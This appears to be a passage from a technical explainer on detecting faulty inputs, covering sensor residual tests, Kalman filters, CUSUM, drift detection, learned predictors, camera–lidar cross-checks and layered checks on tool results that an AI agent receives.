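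Designers can also make shared causes of failure less likely. Lopes and colleagues list physical separation and dissimilarity among standard practices in aviation. A radar and a camera of different makes, mounted in different places, share fewer of these causes than two identical cameras side by side.

### The same rule for agents that learn

Everitt and colleagues found a similar counting rule for agents that learn from rewards. They assume that some states are safe and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt, where a state is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing in the shower.

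This assumption is not enough for an ordinary learning agent. It learns a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation with which to detect a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues construct an environment with $n$ risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which even an agent that allows for corruption can lose an average of $1 - 1/n$ in reward per step. With ten risky states, it could earn an average of 0.1 per step when 1 was available.

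The agent can do better if it can learn about a state while it is somewhere else. A household robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. The faulty shower corrupts what the robot receives while it is in the shower, but doesn't affect the conversation in the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0 (if B is corrupt), or 1 and 1 (if A is corrupt). Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and it gets 0 for A and 1 for B from both. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the observed rewards are correct.

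They prove that an agent that can travel between all the states can learn every true reward if, for each state $s'$, at least one of two conditions holds. Either the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state, or the set $S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ of states from which it can observe that reward satisfies

$$|S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q.$$

In the latter case, at most $q$ of the observations are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. If one state may be corrupt, three observations are enough, just as three sensors are enough to outvote a faulty one. A single observation from the safe state is enough to determine the true reward, so the safe state serves the same purpose as the measured track at the depot.

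The proof depends on the limit $q$. Without it, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is consistently corrupt. This is again the common-mode fault, which adding more viewpoints does not remove.

An agent without a second viewpoint can still limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the state with the highest reward, which may be high only because it is corrupt. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This bound assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

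### Faults between an agent and its tools

A tool result often passes through several pieces of software before an agent reads it, and information can go missing at each step. The outside service has an application programming interface (API) that other programs can use to query it. A wrapper, which is code written for the agent, turns the agent's request into an API call and passes back the answer.

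*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited this chain in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. An LLM agent compared documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers to find likely failures, which the researchers then tested by giving an agent ordinary scientific questions. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases for 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

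The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20). For example, the Electron Microscopy Data Bank holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

Agents also misread some results that arrived intact. One agent interpreted a score of 500 from a database of protein–DNA binding sites as a raw count, but the score was a logarithmic measure of statistical significance.

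Singh and colleagues tested cases where they already suspected a problem, so the 91 failures do not mean that 46% of tool calls go wrong. They point out that the shares for the API and wrapper may not hold elsewhere either. They also count more than wrong values as silent failures. In eight cases a whole function was missing from the interface, which misleads a user only if the agent answers as though it had used the function.

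### Where to put the checks

A check has to draw on information from before the point where the fault occurred. Three failures from the audit show how this works:

- The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, dropped the genome quality scores that the API had returned. Comparing the wrapper's output with the raw API response would reveal the loss.
- The API of BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, gave no organism for one model, although the website did. The wrapper and the API agree here, so the check has to use the website.
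- A search that stops at 1,000 entries gives the same incomplete list when the agent repeats it. Asking the database separately for the total number of matches would expose the gap.

Some of these checks need to run only occasionally. A wrapper that drops a field does so on every call, so a developer can find the fault by testing the wrapper before release and again whenever the service changes. But a fare can go out of date within hours, so the travel agent needs to check it each time. Singh and colleagues recommend both periodic tests and warnings during use. They also want tools to report their known limits in machine-readable form, so that a warning such as "first 1,000 results only" can reach the final answer.

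Checks on individual sources should come before any step that combines the sources. If the vehicle averages readings of 33, 33 and 30 km/h and passes on only the result, later software receives an ordinary speed of 32 km/h, with no sign that one sensor was low. Wan and Keviczky's system avoids this by comparing each sensor's reading with the prediction before merging the readings that pass.

Actions that could do the most harm if wrong justify a further check just before the agent takes them, because an error can enter after the earlier checks. Before paying, the travel agent can fetch the fare again from the airline and compare the booking dates with the user's original message. Comparing them with its own summary of that message would miss any mistake in the summary.

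## Testing sensor readings against a prediction

A developer who has a prediction to compare a reading with must still decide how large a difference counts as a fault. The residual, the reported value minus the predicted one, is almost never zero, because readings and predictions both contain noise. If the wheel sensor reports 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) and the prediction is 8.1 m/s, the residual of 0.5 m/s might come from a fault or from noise. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how much the residual varies when the sensor is working correctly.

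### Predicting the next reading

Predictions for signals that change over time often come from a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting a quantity and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. The Kalman filter is so common in research on aircraft air-data sensors that Lopes and colleagues sort the model-based methods they review by whether each one uses the filter.

For the delivery vehicle, the filter keeps an estimate of the true speed and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. One round, a tenth of a second long, might go like this:

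1. The last estimate was 8.0 m/s, and the motor is accelerating the vehicle at 1 m/s². The filter predicts 8.1 m/s.
2. The last estimate had a variance of 0.032. The filter adds 0.008 for gusts, bumps and anything else its model leaves out, so the prediction has a variance of 0.040.
3. The wheel sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s, which is a variance of 0.16. The residual should therefore have a variance of $S = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$, or a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s.
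4. The sensor reports 8.6 m/s, so the residual $r$ is 0.5.
5. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction, called the gain, is $0.04/0.20 = 0.2$, so the new estimate is 8.2 m/s. Its variance is again 0.032, and the next round begins.

The fault test belongs between the last two steps, before the reading can influence the estimate. It squares the residual and divides by the expected variance:

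$$D^2 = \frac{r^2}{S} = \frac{0.25}{0.20} = 1.25.$$

With several readings at once, $r$ becomes a vector and $S$ a matrix, and the formula becomes $D^2 = r^{\top} S^{-1} r$. The inverse of $S$ gives less weight to noisy readings and accounts for errors that tend to occur together.

If the sensors are working correctly and their noise follows a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values. A developer can pick an acceptable false alarm rate and look up the matching threshold. For a rate of 1% per test, the US Air Force Academy course notes *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* give thresholds of 6.63 for one reading and 13.28 for four. The vehicle's $D^2$ of 1.25 is well below 6.63, and the wheel reading would have to differ from the prediction by about 1.15 m/s to raise an alarm.

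The filter calculates $S$ from its model and the sensor's usual noise, so a sensor fault does not increase $S$. The test can therefore detect a fault when the residual grows large relative to $S$. But the filter's reported uncertainty also stays small while a bad sensor pulls its estimate away from the truth, so a developer can't use that uncertainty as evidence that the sensor is sound.

### One reading at a time

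The prediction does not have to come from a filter. The vehicle can also use the speed from its satellite positioning (GPS) receiver as a prediction of its wheel speed. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in the GPS speed and 0.4 m/s in the wheel speed. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

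A common rule raises an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, which here means 1.5 m/s. Normal noise exceeds this limit in only 0.27% of tests. But the vehicle runs ten tests a second, or 36,000 an hour, so it gets about 97 false alarms an hour, or one every 37 seconds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) mentions inertial sensors on drones that can reach 1,000 readings a second. At that rate, the same rule would give about 9,700 false alarms an hour.

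The rule also misses most readings from a bad sensor. Suppose the wheel sensor develops a bias of 1 m/s (3.6 km/h). The residuals then scatter around two standard deviations instead of zero. A residual crosses the limit only if noise adds at least one more standard deviation, which happens in about 16% of samples.

Lowering the threshold detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. In an exercise from USAFA ECE, the error in a GPS range measurement grows by 3 m every second, and the residual has a standard deviation of 5 m. If the residual grows as fast as the error and there is no other noise, the test detects the fault after 5.0 seconds with a threshold of 8.83 for $D^2$, and after 3.3 seconds with a threshold of 4. But the lower threshold raises the false alarm rate from 0.3% to 4.6% of tests.

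A fixed threshold is also awkward when the model predicts better in some conditions than in others. Dhyani, van der El and colleagues (2026) use adaptive thresholds in *Multiple sensor fault diagnosis for safe navigation of autonomous surface vessels*. They assume upper limits on sensor noise and on disturbances to the vessel, then calculate the largest residual that fault-free sensors could produce at each moment. As long as those limits hold, any larger residual must come from a fault. Higher limits make false alarms rarer but hide small faults, so the developer still faces the same trade-off. Dhyani and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of two real vessels.

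### Adding up small residuals

Testing each reading separately throws away useful information. One residual of 1 m/s is unremarkable for the vehicle, but six in a row on the same side of zero are very unlikely unless something is wrong. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of such evidence. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives its update rule for upward shifts as

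$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

where $z_n$ is the latest residual in standard deviations. The test raises an alarm when $C_n$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every step, so ordinary noise tends to pull the total down, and the total restarts at zero whenever it would become negative. A second total, with the signs reversed, watches for downward shifts.

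The best allowance $k$ is half the shift that the developer most wants to detect, so $k = 1$ for a bias of two standard deviations. The following example uses made-up residuals from a wheel sensor that reads 1 m/s too high, and sets the limit $h$ to 5.

| Sample | Residual (m/s) | In standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
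| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth sample, although no single residual reaches the three-sigma limit of 1.5 m/s.

Bourazas gives a formula, due to David Siegmund, for the average number of samples before one of these totals crosses its limit:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}.$$

With $k = 1$ and $h = 5$, a sound sensor gives a false alarm about once every 113,000 samples in each direction. With both directions running, there is a false alarm about every 57,000 samples, or roughly every hour and a half. The same formula gives the average delay after a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations if $k$ is replaced with $k - \delta$. For the 1 m/s bias, $k - \delta$ is $-1$ and the average delay is 5.7 samples.

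| Test | False alarms per hour | Average delay for a 1 m/s bias |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, limit 3 sigma | 97 | 0.6 s |
| Single reading, limit 4.3 sigma | 0.6 | 9 s |
| CUSUM, allowance 1 sigma, limit 5 sigma | 0.6 | 0.6 s |

The CUSUM is barely faster than the three-sigma test, which flags 16% of samples and so takes about six samples to flag the first one. But the CUSUM raises about 150 times fewer false alarms.

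One false alarm every hour and a half may still be too many for a vehicle that drives all day. Raising the limit from 5 to 8 increases the interval between false alarms to more than 600 hours and adds only three samples to the detection delay. The interval grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows in proportion to it.

A test tuned for one size of fault can be slow to catch another. The test with an allowance of 1 takes about 94 seconds to detect a bias of 0.25 m/s, or half a standard deviation. An allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 18 reduce the delay to 7 seconds with about the same false alarm rate, but the 1 m/s bias then takes 1.1 seconds to detect instead of 0.6. Very large jumps can be detected without accumulation, so engineers often run a single-reading test alongside the CUSUM, as Bourazas notes.

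### When the noise does not fit the assumptions

All these CUSUM figures assume that the noise in each residual is independent of the noise in the previous one. This assumption often fails for readings taken a tenth of a second apart. For instance, a GPS receiver may smooth its speed over several samples, so one high reading tends to follow another. The CUSUM adds up these runs as if each reading were independent evidence.

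Bourazas gives an example in which half of each deviation carries over to the next sample. A CUSUM designed for one false alarm every 200 samples then gives one every 38. If the carry-over is negative, so that high readings tend to precede low ones, the interval grows to 743 samples and the test becomes slow to react. The vehicle's test is more sensitive to correlation because it has a higher limit. By a rough estimate, the same positive correlation would shorten the time between its false alarms from an hour and a half to a minute or less. The single-reading test would still flag about 97 samples an hour, but they would come in clusters.

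The standard remedy is to model the correlation, subtract the part of each residual that the previous one predicts, and run the CUSUM on the remainder. A developer can also allow for correlation when setting the limit, using the tables in *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997). *Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation* reports that sampling faster and raising the limit can cut false alarms considerably without making true alarms rarer, even when the faster sampling introduces moderate correlation. Reading the sensor less often therefore isn't necessarily better.

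The false alarm rate also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the residual has the same standard deviation of 0.5 m/s but takes large values more often than it would under a normal distribution. If it follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of such noise, the three-sigma rule gives about 500 false alarms an hour instead of 97. *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* notes that few studies of fault detection allow for noise that is not normal. The figure of 600 hours for the higher CUSUM limit depends heavily on both assumptions, so a developer should check it by running the test on long recordings from working sensors.

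### How a slow drift escapes

After each test, the Kalman filter moves its estimate towards the reading, so when a sensor drifts slowly, the prediction drifts too. No choice of threshold removes this weakness.

Take the filter from before, which has a gain of 0.2, and suppose it has no source of speed other than the wheel sensor. The vehicle travels at a steady speed while the wheel reading drifts upwards by 0.01 m/s per step. At each step the filter removes a fifth of the residual and the drift adds 0.01, so apart from noise

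$$r_{n+1} = 0.8\,r_n + 0.01.$$

The residual stops growing at 0.05 m/s, when a fifth of it equals 0.01 m/s. But the error in the reading keeps growing, to 1 m/s after ten seconds and 6 m/s after a minute, and the filter's estimate stays only 0.04 m/s behind the reading.

A residual of 0.05 m/s is about a ninth of its standard deviation, so the chi-square test has almost no chance of detecting it. The CUSUM with an allowance of one standard deviation doesn't help either, because the allowance subtracts far more at each step than the drift adds. If the vehicle's speed controller uses the drifting sensor, the fault is even harder to detect, because the controller holds the reading steady and the true speed drifts instead.

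Lee and O'Laughlin found the same effect in simulated flights in *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*. Their system combined GPS with inertial sensing, which tracks an aircraft's movement from its accelerations and rotations. They made the measured distance to one satellite drift at rates between 0.1 and 2 m/s. At 2 m/s the residual rose clearly above its normal scatter, but at 0.2 m/s or less it stayed within about one or two standard deviations, even though they plotted it without random measurement noise. They explain that the filter treats a slowly growing error as part of the aircraft's real motion.

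### Catching a drift

One remedy is to compare the suspect sensor with a reference it cannot influence. If the vehicle compares its drifting wheel speed directly with GPS speed, the difference grows as fast as the error. The CUSUM with an allowance of 1 and a limit of 5 would detect this drift after about seven seconds, when the wheel speed reads about 0.7 m/s too high. A slower drift would trigger the alarm later, but the error by then would be about as large or smaller.

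Another remedy is to average the residuals over a longer window, which reduces the noise but leaves a steady offset unchanged. For the filter with a gain of 0.2, the offset of 0.05 m/s would reach three standard deviations of the average with a window of about 720 residuals. Collecting them takes 72 seconds, and by then the wheel sensor is off by 7.2 m/s. If the drift were ten times slower, the offset would be ten times smaller and the window would have to be a hundred times longer. The error at detection would then be ten times larger, and a plain range check would sound an alarm first.

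Averaging the residuals reveals a tiny steady offset sooner than averaging their squares, because squaring discards the sign that distinguishes the offset from noise. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) pairs a test of single readings with a moving average of $D^2$ for gradual and persistent faults. But in the vehicle's case, the offset raises the average of $D^2$ only from 1 to 1.0125. Detecting that change at three standard deviations would take more than three hours, compared with 72 seconds for the signed average.

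Long windows work better when other measurements limit how far the filter can follow the fault. The extrapolation method, one of two that Lee and O'Laughlin tested, examines the residual over 2.5 minutes and also averages it over 10 and 30 minutes. An earlier patent, *Integrated inertial/GPS navigation system*, presents such long-interval analysis as a way to keep a slow GPS failure from contaminating the navigation result before it is detected. MITRE's 2025 patent, *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation*, describes several monitors that accumulate the same statistic over different periods, each with its own threshold. Short periods suit sudden faults, while long ones suit drift.

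A third remedy is to predict without the suspect sensor. Since the developer doesn't know which sensor will fail, the system runs one filter with all the sensors and others that each omit one. USAFA ECE's *Fault Detection*, an interactive demonstration, does this with five satellites, one of which develops an error that grows by 3 m every second. A test that sums $D^2$ over 30 seconds detects the fault 30 to 60 seconds after it starts. The exercise described earlier gave a detection time of 5 seconds for the same rate of growth and a similar level of noise. Much of the difference probably comes from the exercise's assumption that the filter doesn't follow the error.

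The healthy satellites' residuals soon cross the threshold in the main filter too, because the bad satellite has shifted the estimate that the filter uses to predict all five satellites' readings. Only the filter that omits the bad satellite keeps normal residuals throughout. When the error grows by only 0.5 m per second, the single-reading test performs poorly for the whole run, but the 30-second test still detects the fault and the separate filters still identify the satellite.

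The other method that Lee and O'Laughlin tested, solution separation, compares the positions that such filters calculate. It uses the filters' uncertainties to calculate a distance and guarantees that the probability of the position error exceeding that distance undetected is at most 0.1%, however slowly the error grows. The extrapolation method has no such proof and needs extensive simulation instead. However, the distance that solution separation guarantees tends to be large, which limits when pilots can rely on the system.

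When an error grew at 0.1 m/s, both methods took about 25 minutes to detect it, by which time the measured distance was wrong by about 150 m. Lee and O'Laughlin set very strict thresholds, allowing one false alarm in 100,000 hours. To convert this rate into a threshold for each test, they assumed that samples become independent only after about two minutes, which gives 30 independent tests an hour. Both methods correctly identified the faulty satellite in every case. But removing it left only four satellites, and the guaranteed distance under solution separation grew to 1,700 m. The limit for the landing approach was 555 m, so the approach would have been unavailable for almost 45 minutes.

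### Predictions learned from data

Physical models take work to build, and for some machines nobody knows the equations well enough. A developer can instead train a model on past recordings to learn how the sensors normally relate to one another, then use it to predict each reading. A 2024 review by Lopes and colleagues covers more than 40 papers. Most of them use physical models, but learned models became popular in the six years before the review.

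Nuclear plants are a long-standing application. Technicians have traditionally recalibrated sensors on a fixed schedule, often during refuelling shutdowns, including many that had not drifted. A model that predicts each sensor's reading from the others can show between shutdowns which sensors have drifted and need recalibrating.

Many of these models work by similarity. They store records of the plant in healthy operation, each containing the readings of all the sensors at one moment. When a new set of readings arrives, the model measures its distance $d_i$ from each stored record $x_i$ and predicts a weighted average:

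$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-d_i^2/2b^2}.$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This version is known as kernel regression.

The delivery vehicle could do the same with two signals, wheel speed and GPS speed. Suppose it has a record for every 3 km/h from 0 to 60, and the two signals are equal in each record. The vehicle is travelling at 33 km/h, but its wheel sensor reads 30. The pair (30, 33) is equally far from the records (30, 30) and (33, 33), so the model predicts 31.5 for both signals. The wheel sensor has a residual of −1.5 km/h, which is half the true error, and the healthy GPS receiver has a residual of +1.5 km/h.

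This is much like the Kalman filter following a drift, because the bad reading has influenced its own prediction. Engineers who build these models measure the effect with auto-sensitivity, the share of a sensor's error that reappears in its own prediction, and cross-sensitivity, the share that appears in another sensor's prediction. Both are 0.5 here. If the model leaves wheel speed out of the distance calculation, it predicts a wheel speed of 33 and the full error of 3 km/h appears in the residual. Adding more signals also helps, since each bad one then has less influence on which records count as similar.

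A small prediction error on healthy data is poor evidence that a model will catch faults. A model that copied every reading to its output would have no prediction error and would never detect a fault. To measure detection, a developer has to add known errors to the readings and see how much of each one appears in the residual.

Neural networks can replace the stored records and learn more complicated relations. Jombo and colleagues describe several kinds. Recurrent networks carry information forward from earlier readings, which suits signals that depend on their own past. Researchers have used them to diagnose sensor faults in autonomous underwater vehicles. An autoencoder compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. If its training data contained only healthy operation, it should reconstruct familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly,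 so the reconstruction error serves as a residual. But the suspect reading is again one of the inputs, so a network that reconstructs too well will also reproduce the fault.

Other networks learn to classify readings as healthy or faulty. Training them requires examples of faults, which are scarce, and Jombo and colleagues mention work that trains a network to generate artificial ones. They also warn that existing methods often handle only specific known faults. A predictor trained on healthy data avoids this limitation because a fault can produce a large residual even if the predictor has never seen it before.

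But it needs data recorded from healthy sensors. If the wheel sensor already read 3 km/h low when the developer made the recordings, the data pairs a wheel speed of 30 km/h with a GPS speed of 33 km/h, and the model learns that this difference is normal. The residual then stays near zero for as long as the fault lasts, and the correct readings trigger the alarm once a mechanic replaces the sensor.

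Retraining can cause the same problem gradually. Jombo and colleagues recommend continuous learning so that a monitor can adapt to changing conditions. Suppose the wheel sensor drifts by 0.1 km/h a day and the developer retrains the model every week on the previous week's readings. The difference between the reading and the prediction never grows much beyond 1 km/h, even though the sensor is off by 3 km/h after a month. The developer can keep a fixed set of records from just after a calibration and compare each retrained model with them.

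Learned predictors can also raise alarms when the sensors are right. On an icy hill the vehicle's wheels may spin at 40 km/h while it climbs at 20, and a model with no records of wheelspin will produce a large residual. A similarity-based model predicts a weighted average of its records, so its prediction cannot fall outside their range. If the records stop at 50 km/h and the vehicle joins a faster road at 60, the model predicts at most 50 and flags two correct readings.

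A developer can have the model report how far the current readings are from the nearest record, as a sign that its prediction may be unreliable. This distance doesn't separate rare conditions from faults, because both move the readings away from every record. In the wheelspin case, the vehicle could check its accelerometer. If the wheel speed jumped from 20 to 40 km/h in a second, the vehicle would have had to accelerate at 5.6 m/s² to match, so a much lower measured acceleration would show that it had not sped up that much. That would support the GPS speed, but it wouldn't show whether the wheels were spinning or the wheel sensor had failed.

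## Checking images, text and tool results

A developer can check a speed or temperature reading by subtracting a predicted value from it. A camera image, however, contains millions of pixel values, and a slight change of viewpoint alters nearly all of them. A tool result may be a list of hotels or a paragraph of text. To check inputs like these, the developer first has to extract something that another source can confirm, such as the position of a pedestrian or the total on a bill.

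### Comparing what different sensors detect

Driverless vehicles often carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Pixels and laser reflections are not directly comparable, but the objects that software detects in them are. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* gives the comparison of lidar and camera obstacles as an example of a diagnostic test. One round of it might go like this:

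1. Each sensor's software produces a list of objects, with a type, position and size for each one.
2. The monitor converts all positions to the same coordinates and the same moment.
3. It pairs objects that lie close together.
4. It reports a disagreement if an object has no partner, or if two paired objects differ by more than a set tolerance.

Small errors in the conversion can look like sensor faults. *Sensor Fusion Models in Autonomous Systems* (Mittal, Gupta and Gupta, 2026) warns about misaligned timestamps. If a car approaches at a relative speed of 60 km/h and two sensors' timestamps are misaligned by a tenth of a second, their measured positions for the car will differ by about 1.7 metres.

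Different faults change the object lists in different ways. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents software that adds faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. For lidar, it removes or weakens reflections, adds false ones, or shifts the whole scene. When the lidar is compared with the camera, removed reflections would show up as missing objects and false reflections as extra ones. A lidar mounted one degree off would shift every object sideways in proportion to its distance, by 17 cm at 10 metres and 87 cm at 50 metres.

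*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an object-level monitor on a Volkswagen in a car park. The monitor ignores objects outside a zone whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, because comparing everything would cause many unnecessary alarms. The researchers placed a box bearing a picture of a car in the road. The camera software classified it as a truck, while the lidar software assigned it to no vehicle type. When the box entered the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote among several detectors, but the test used only two, so the monitor could detect a disagreement but not resolve it. The paper reports no detection or false alarm rates.

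*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports test results for a system in which radar locates a possible obstacle and the camera checks only that spot, without having to identify the object. On its own, the camera check confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles. The whole system braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all three staged sessions without one. Three sessions are a small sample, but if the true false alarm rate were below a third, the system would brake in all three less than 4% of the time. In ordinary driving, the system braked in 29 of 33 sessions, and a manual review found a real obstacle each time. A higher threshold should reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss some real obstacles.

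### Disagreement without a fault

Healthy sensors often disagree. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, without adding any faults. For each of 187,544 human-annotated objects, they recorded which detector found it. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

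| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Share of detected objects that only one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 25% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 42% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 53% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 54% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 45% |

A monitor that flagged every unmatched object would therefore raise alarms almost constantly. It would also miss the 5.2% of nearby objects that neither detector found, because those objects would produce no mismatch.

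The type of object matters as much as its distance. The camera was the only detector to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, because a cone reflects few laser pulses. When fewer than five laser points fell on a cone or pedestrian, only the camera found it in 54 to 67% of cases. Occlusion has a similar effect. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van may still be recognisable in an image but return too few laser points for the lidar software to detect.

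Cao and colleagues did not study weather, because it varies by scene rather than by object. Rain and fog scatter laser light and blur images but affect radar less, so a vehicle's lidar, camera and radar can detect different objects in a downpour even when all three are working. Mittal and colleagues mention relying more on radar in heavy rain.

A monitor can allow for this by comparing the rate of disagreement with its usual level. Cao and colleagues mapped how reliably each sensor detects objects at each position around the vehicle. They used the map to improve detection, but it could also serve as a baseline. Of 200 objects at 10 to 30 metres, the camera should detect about 23 that the lidar misses, with a standard deviation of 4.5 if the objects are independent. A count of 40 would be almost four standard deviations too high and would suggest that the lidar is failing. Consecutive images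 show many of the same objects, though, so the count varies more than this and the threshold for an alarm has to be higher.

### Checking motion over time

Physical objects do not vanish, jump sideways or change type from one moment to the next. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this to detect deliberate interference with a vehicle's sensors. The software picks out distinctive points in successive camera images and calculates their positions in three dimensions. It then uses the vehicle's estimated movement to predict where each point will appear in the next image, and averages the distances between the predicted and actual positions. If a false satellite signal places the vehicle a metre to the left, the predicted points shift but the camera's view does not, so the average error rises. Xu and colleagues report detecting every kind of attack they tried within 100 milliseconds,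 during which a vehicle at 30 km/h travels less than a metre.

The way an object moves can also contradict its label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* describes PercepGuard, which tracks each detected object and checks whether its movement fits its label. An object labelled as a pedestrian that moves like a car fails the check. In tests on real and simulated data, PercepGuard caught 99% of attacks by attackers who knew about the defence, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to each tracked object, a vehicle that passes 200 objects on a trip would get about ten false alarms.

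Watching one sensor over time also helps distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting fault. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), a robot navigates by lidar while a learned model reconstructs features of the lidar data. The reconstruction error fluctuates in clear air but usually stays below the alarm threshold. On one route through dense smoke, the error kept growing and the system switched to radar. In a smoke-filled round tunnel, the lidar stopped delivering updates, so the system could not calculate a new error. It switched to radar there because a separate check found that the last lidar measurement was too old. Without that check, the system would have kept using the last error from before the lidar stopped indefinitely.

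Comparing sensors requires a second sensor, and *TRIM* (2026) points out that adding one purely for monitoring isn't always worth the cost. It instead tracks statistics of a lidar detector's internal activations over time to tell when the detector is likely to be missing objects.

### A ladder of checks for tool results

Checks on tool results similarly range from those that need almost no resources to those that need many. A developer can add them in that order and stop when the harm the next check would prevent doesn't justify the resources it needs.

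| Check | Extra cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Almost none | Missing fields, text in place of a number | Any well-formed wrong value |
| Range | Someone has to write the limits | Impossible values, totals that don't add up | Wrong values inside the limits |
| Agreement with earlier results | Stored results | Sudden jumps and contradictions | Faults in a first query, slow drift |
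| Re-query | One more call | Faults that occur once | Faults that repeat |
| Independent source | A second supplier, with fees and delay | Faults in the first service or its wrapper | Causes that affect both sources |
| Reading back the changed state | One more call after acting | Actions that failed or had an unexpected effect | Wrong values that led to no action |

Suppose a car's fuel tank has a capacity of 50 litres and contains 40. A corrupted tool result gives 60. This error of 50% is within the 20 to 60% that Kraishan used for planted numbers. The format check passes because 60 is a valid number. The range check catches the error if the developer has entered the tank's capacity.

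The same 50% error can pass the range check when the tank is emptier. If the tank contains 30 litres, the tool returns 45, which still fits in the tank. The agent needs an earlier result to catch the error. If the level was 31 litres ten minutes ago and nobody has refuelled, a reading of 45 contradicts that earlier result.

A share price that is 20% too high is harder to catch. Suppose the true price is $100 and the tool returns $120.

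- **Format and range.** Both checks pass, because many shares cost $120.
- **Earlier results.** If the agent saw a price of $99 a minute ago, a jump to $120 is suspicious, although prices do sometimes jump. If this is the agent's first query, it has nothing to compare.
- **Re-query.** A fault that occurs once disappears on the second call, and the two answers disagree. An out-of-date price in a cache comes back as $120 again.
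- **Independent source.** A second data supplier gives $100. This reveals the disagreement, even with a repeating fault, but the agent still has to work out which supplier is wrong.
- **Reading back.** If the agent buys ten shares, the account shows a payment of $1,000 instead of the expected $1,200. By then the agent has already bought them.

Reading back doesn't help if the wrong price stops the agent from acting. With $1,100 to spend, the agent would conclude that it cannot afford ten shares, so there would be no purchase to examine. There is also no purchase to examine when an agent only reports the price to a user.

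The read-back also has to use a source other than the original confirmation. If a booking service replies "confirmed", the travel agent can fetch the list of bookings and look for the new one. Rereading the stored reply would only show the same word again.

Checks that compare the results of two queries need a tolerance, since prices and stock counts change between calls. A tolerance of 1% would easily catch the $120 price and ignore most price changes over a few seconds. But for a hotel's last free room, two correct answers a minute apart can contradict each other.

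Format and range checks take so little computation that an agent can run them on every result. Re-querying every result would double the number of calls. At the rates Kraishan measured, and assuming 1% of results are corrupt, re-querying only the results the agent doubted would increase calls by about 27%. But the agent would never re-query the 41% of corrupted results it failed to notice. Re-querying the price before every large purchase, whether or not it looks odd, avoids this problem.

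### Asking a second language model

Free text may have no range to check, so developers often ask a second language model whether the text looks right. If that model sees only the tool result, it cannot tell whether a share really costs $120 or a faulty tool returned the wrong price, because the text is identical in both cases.

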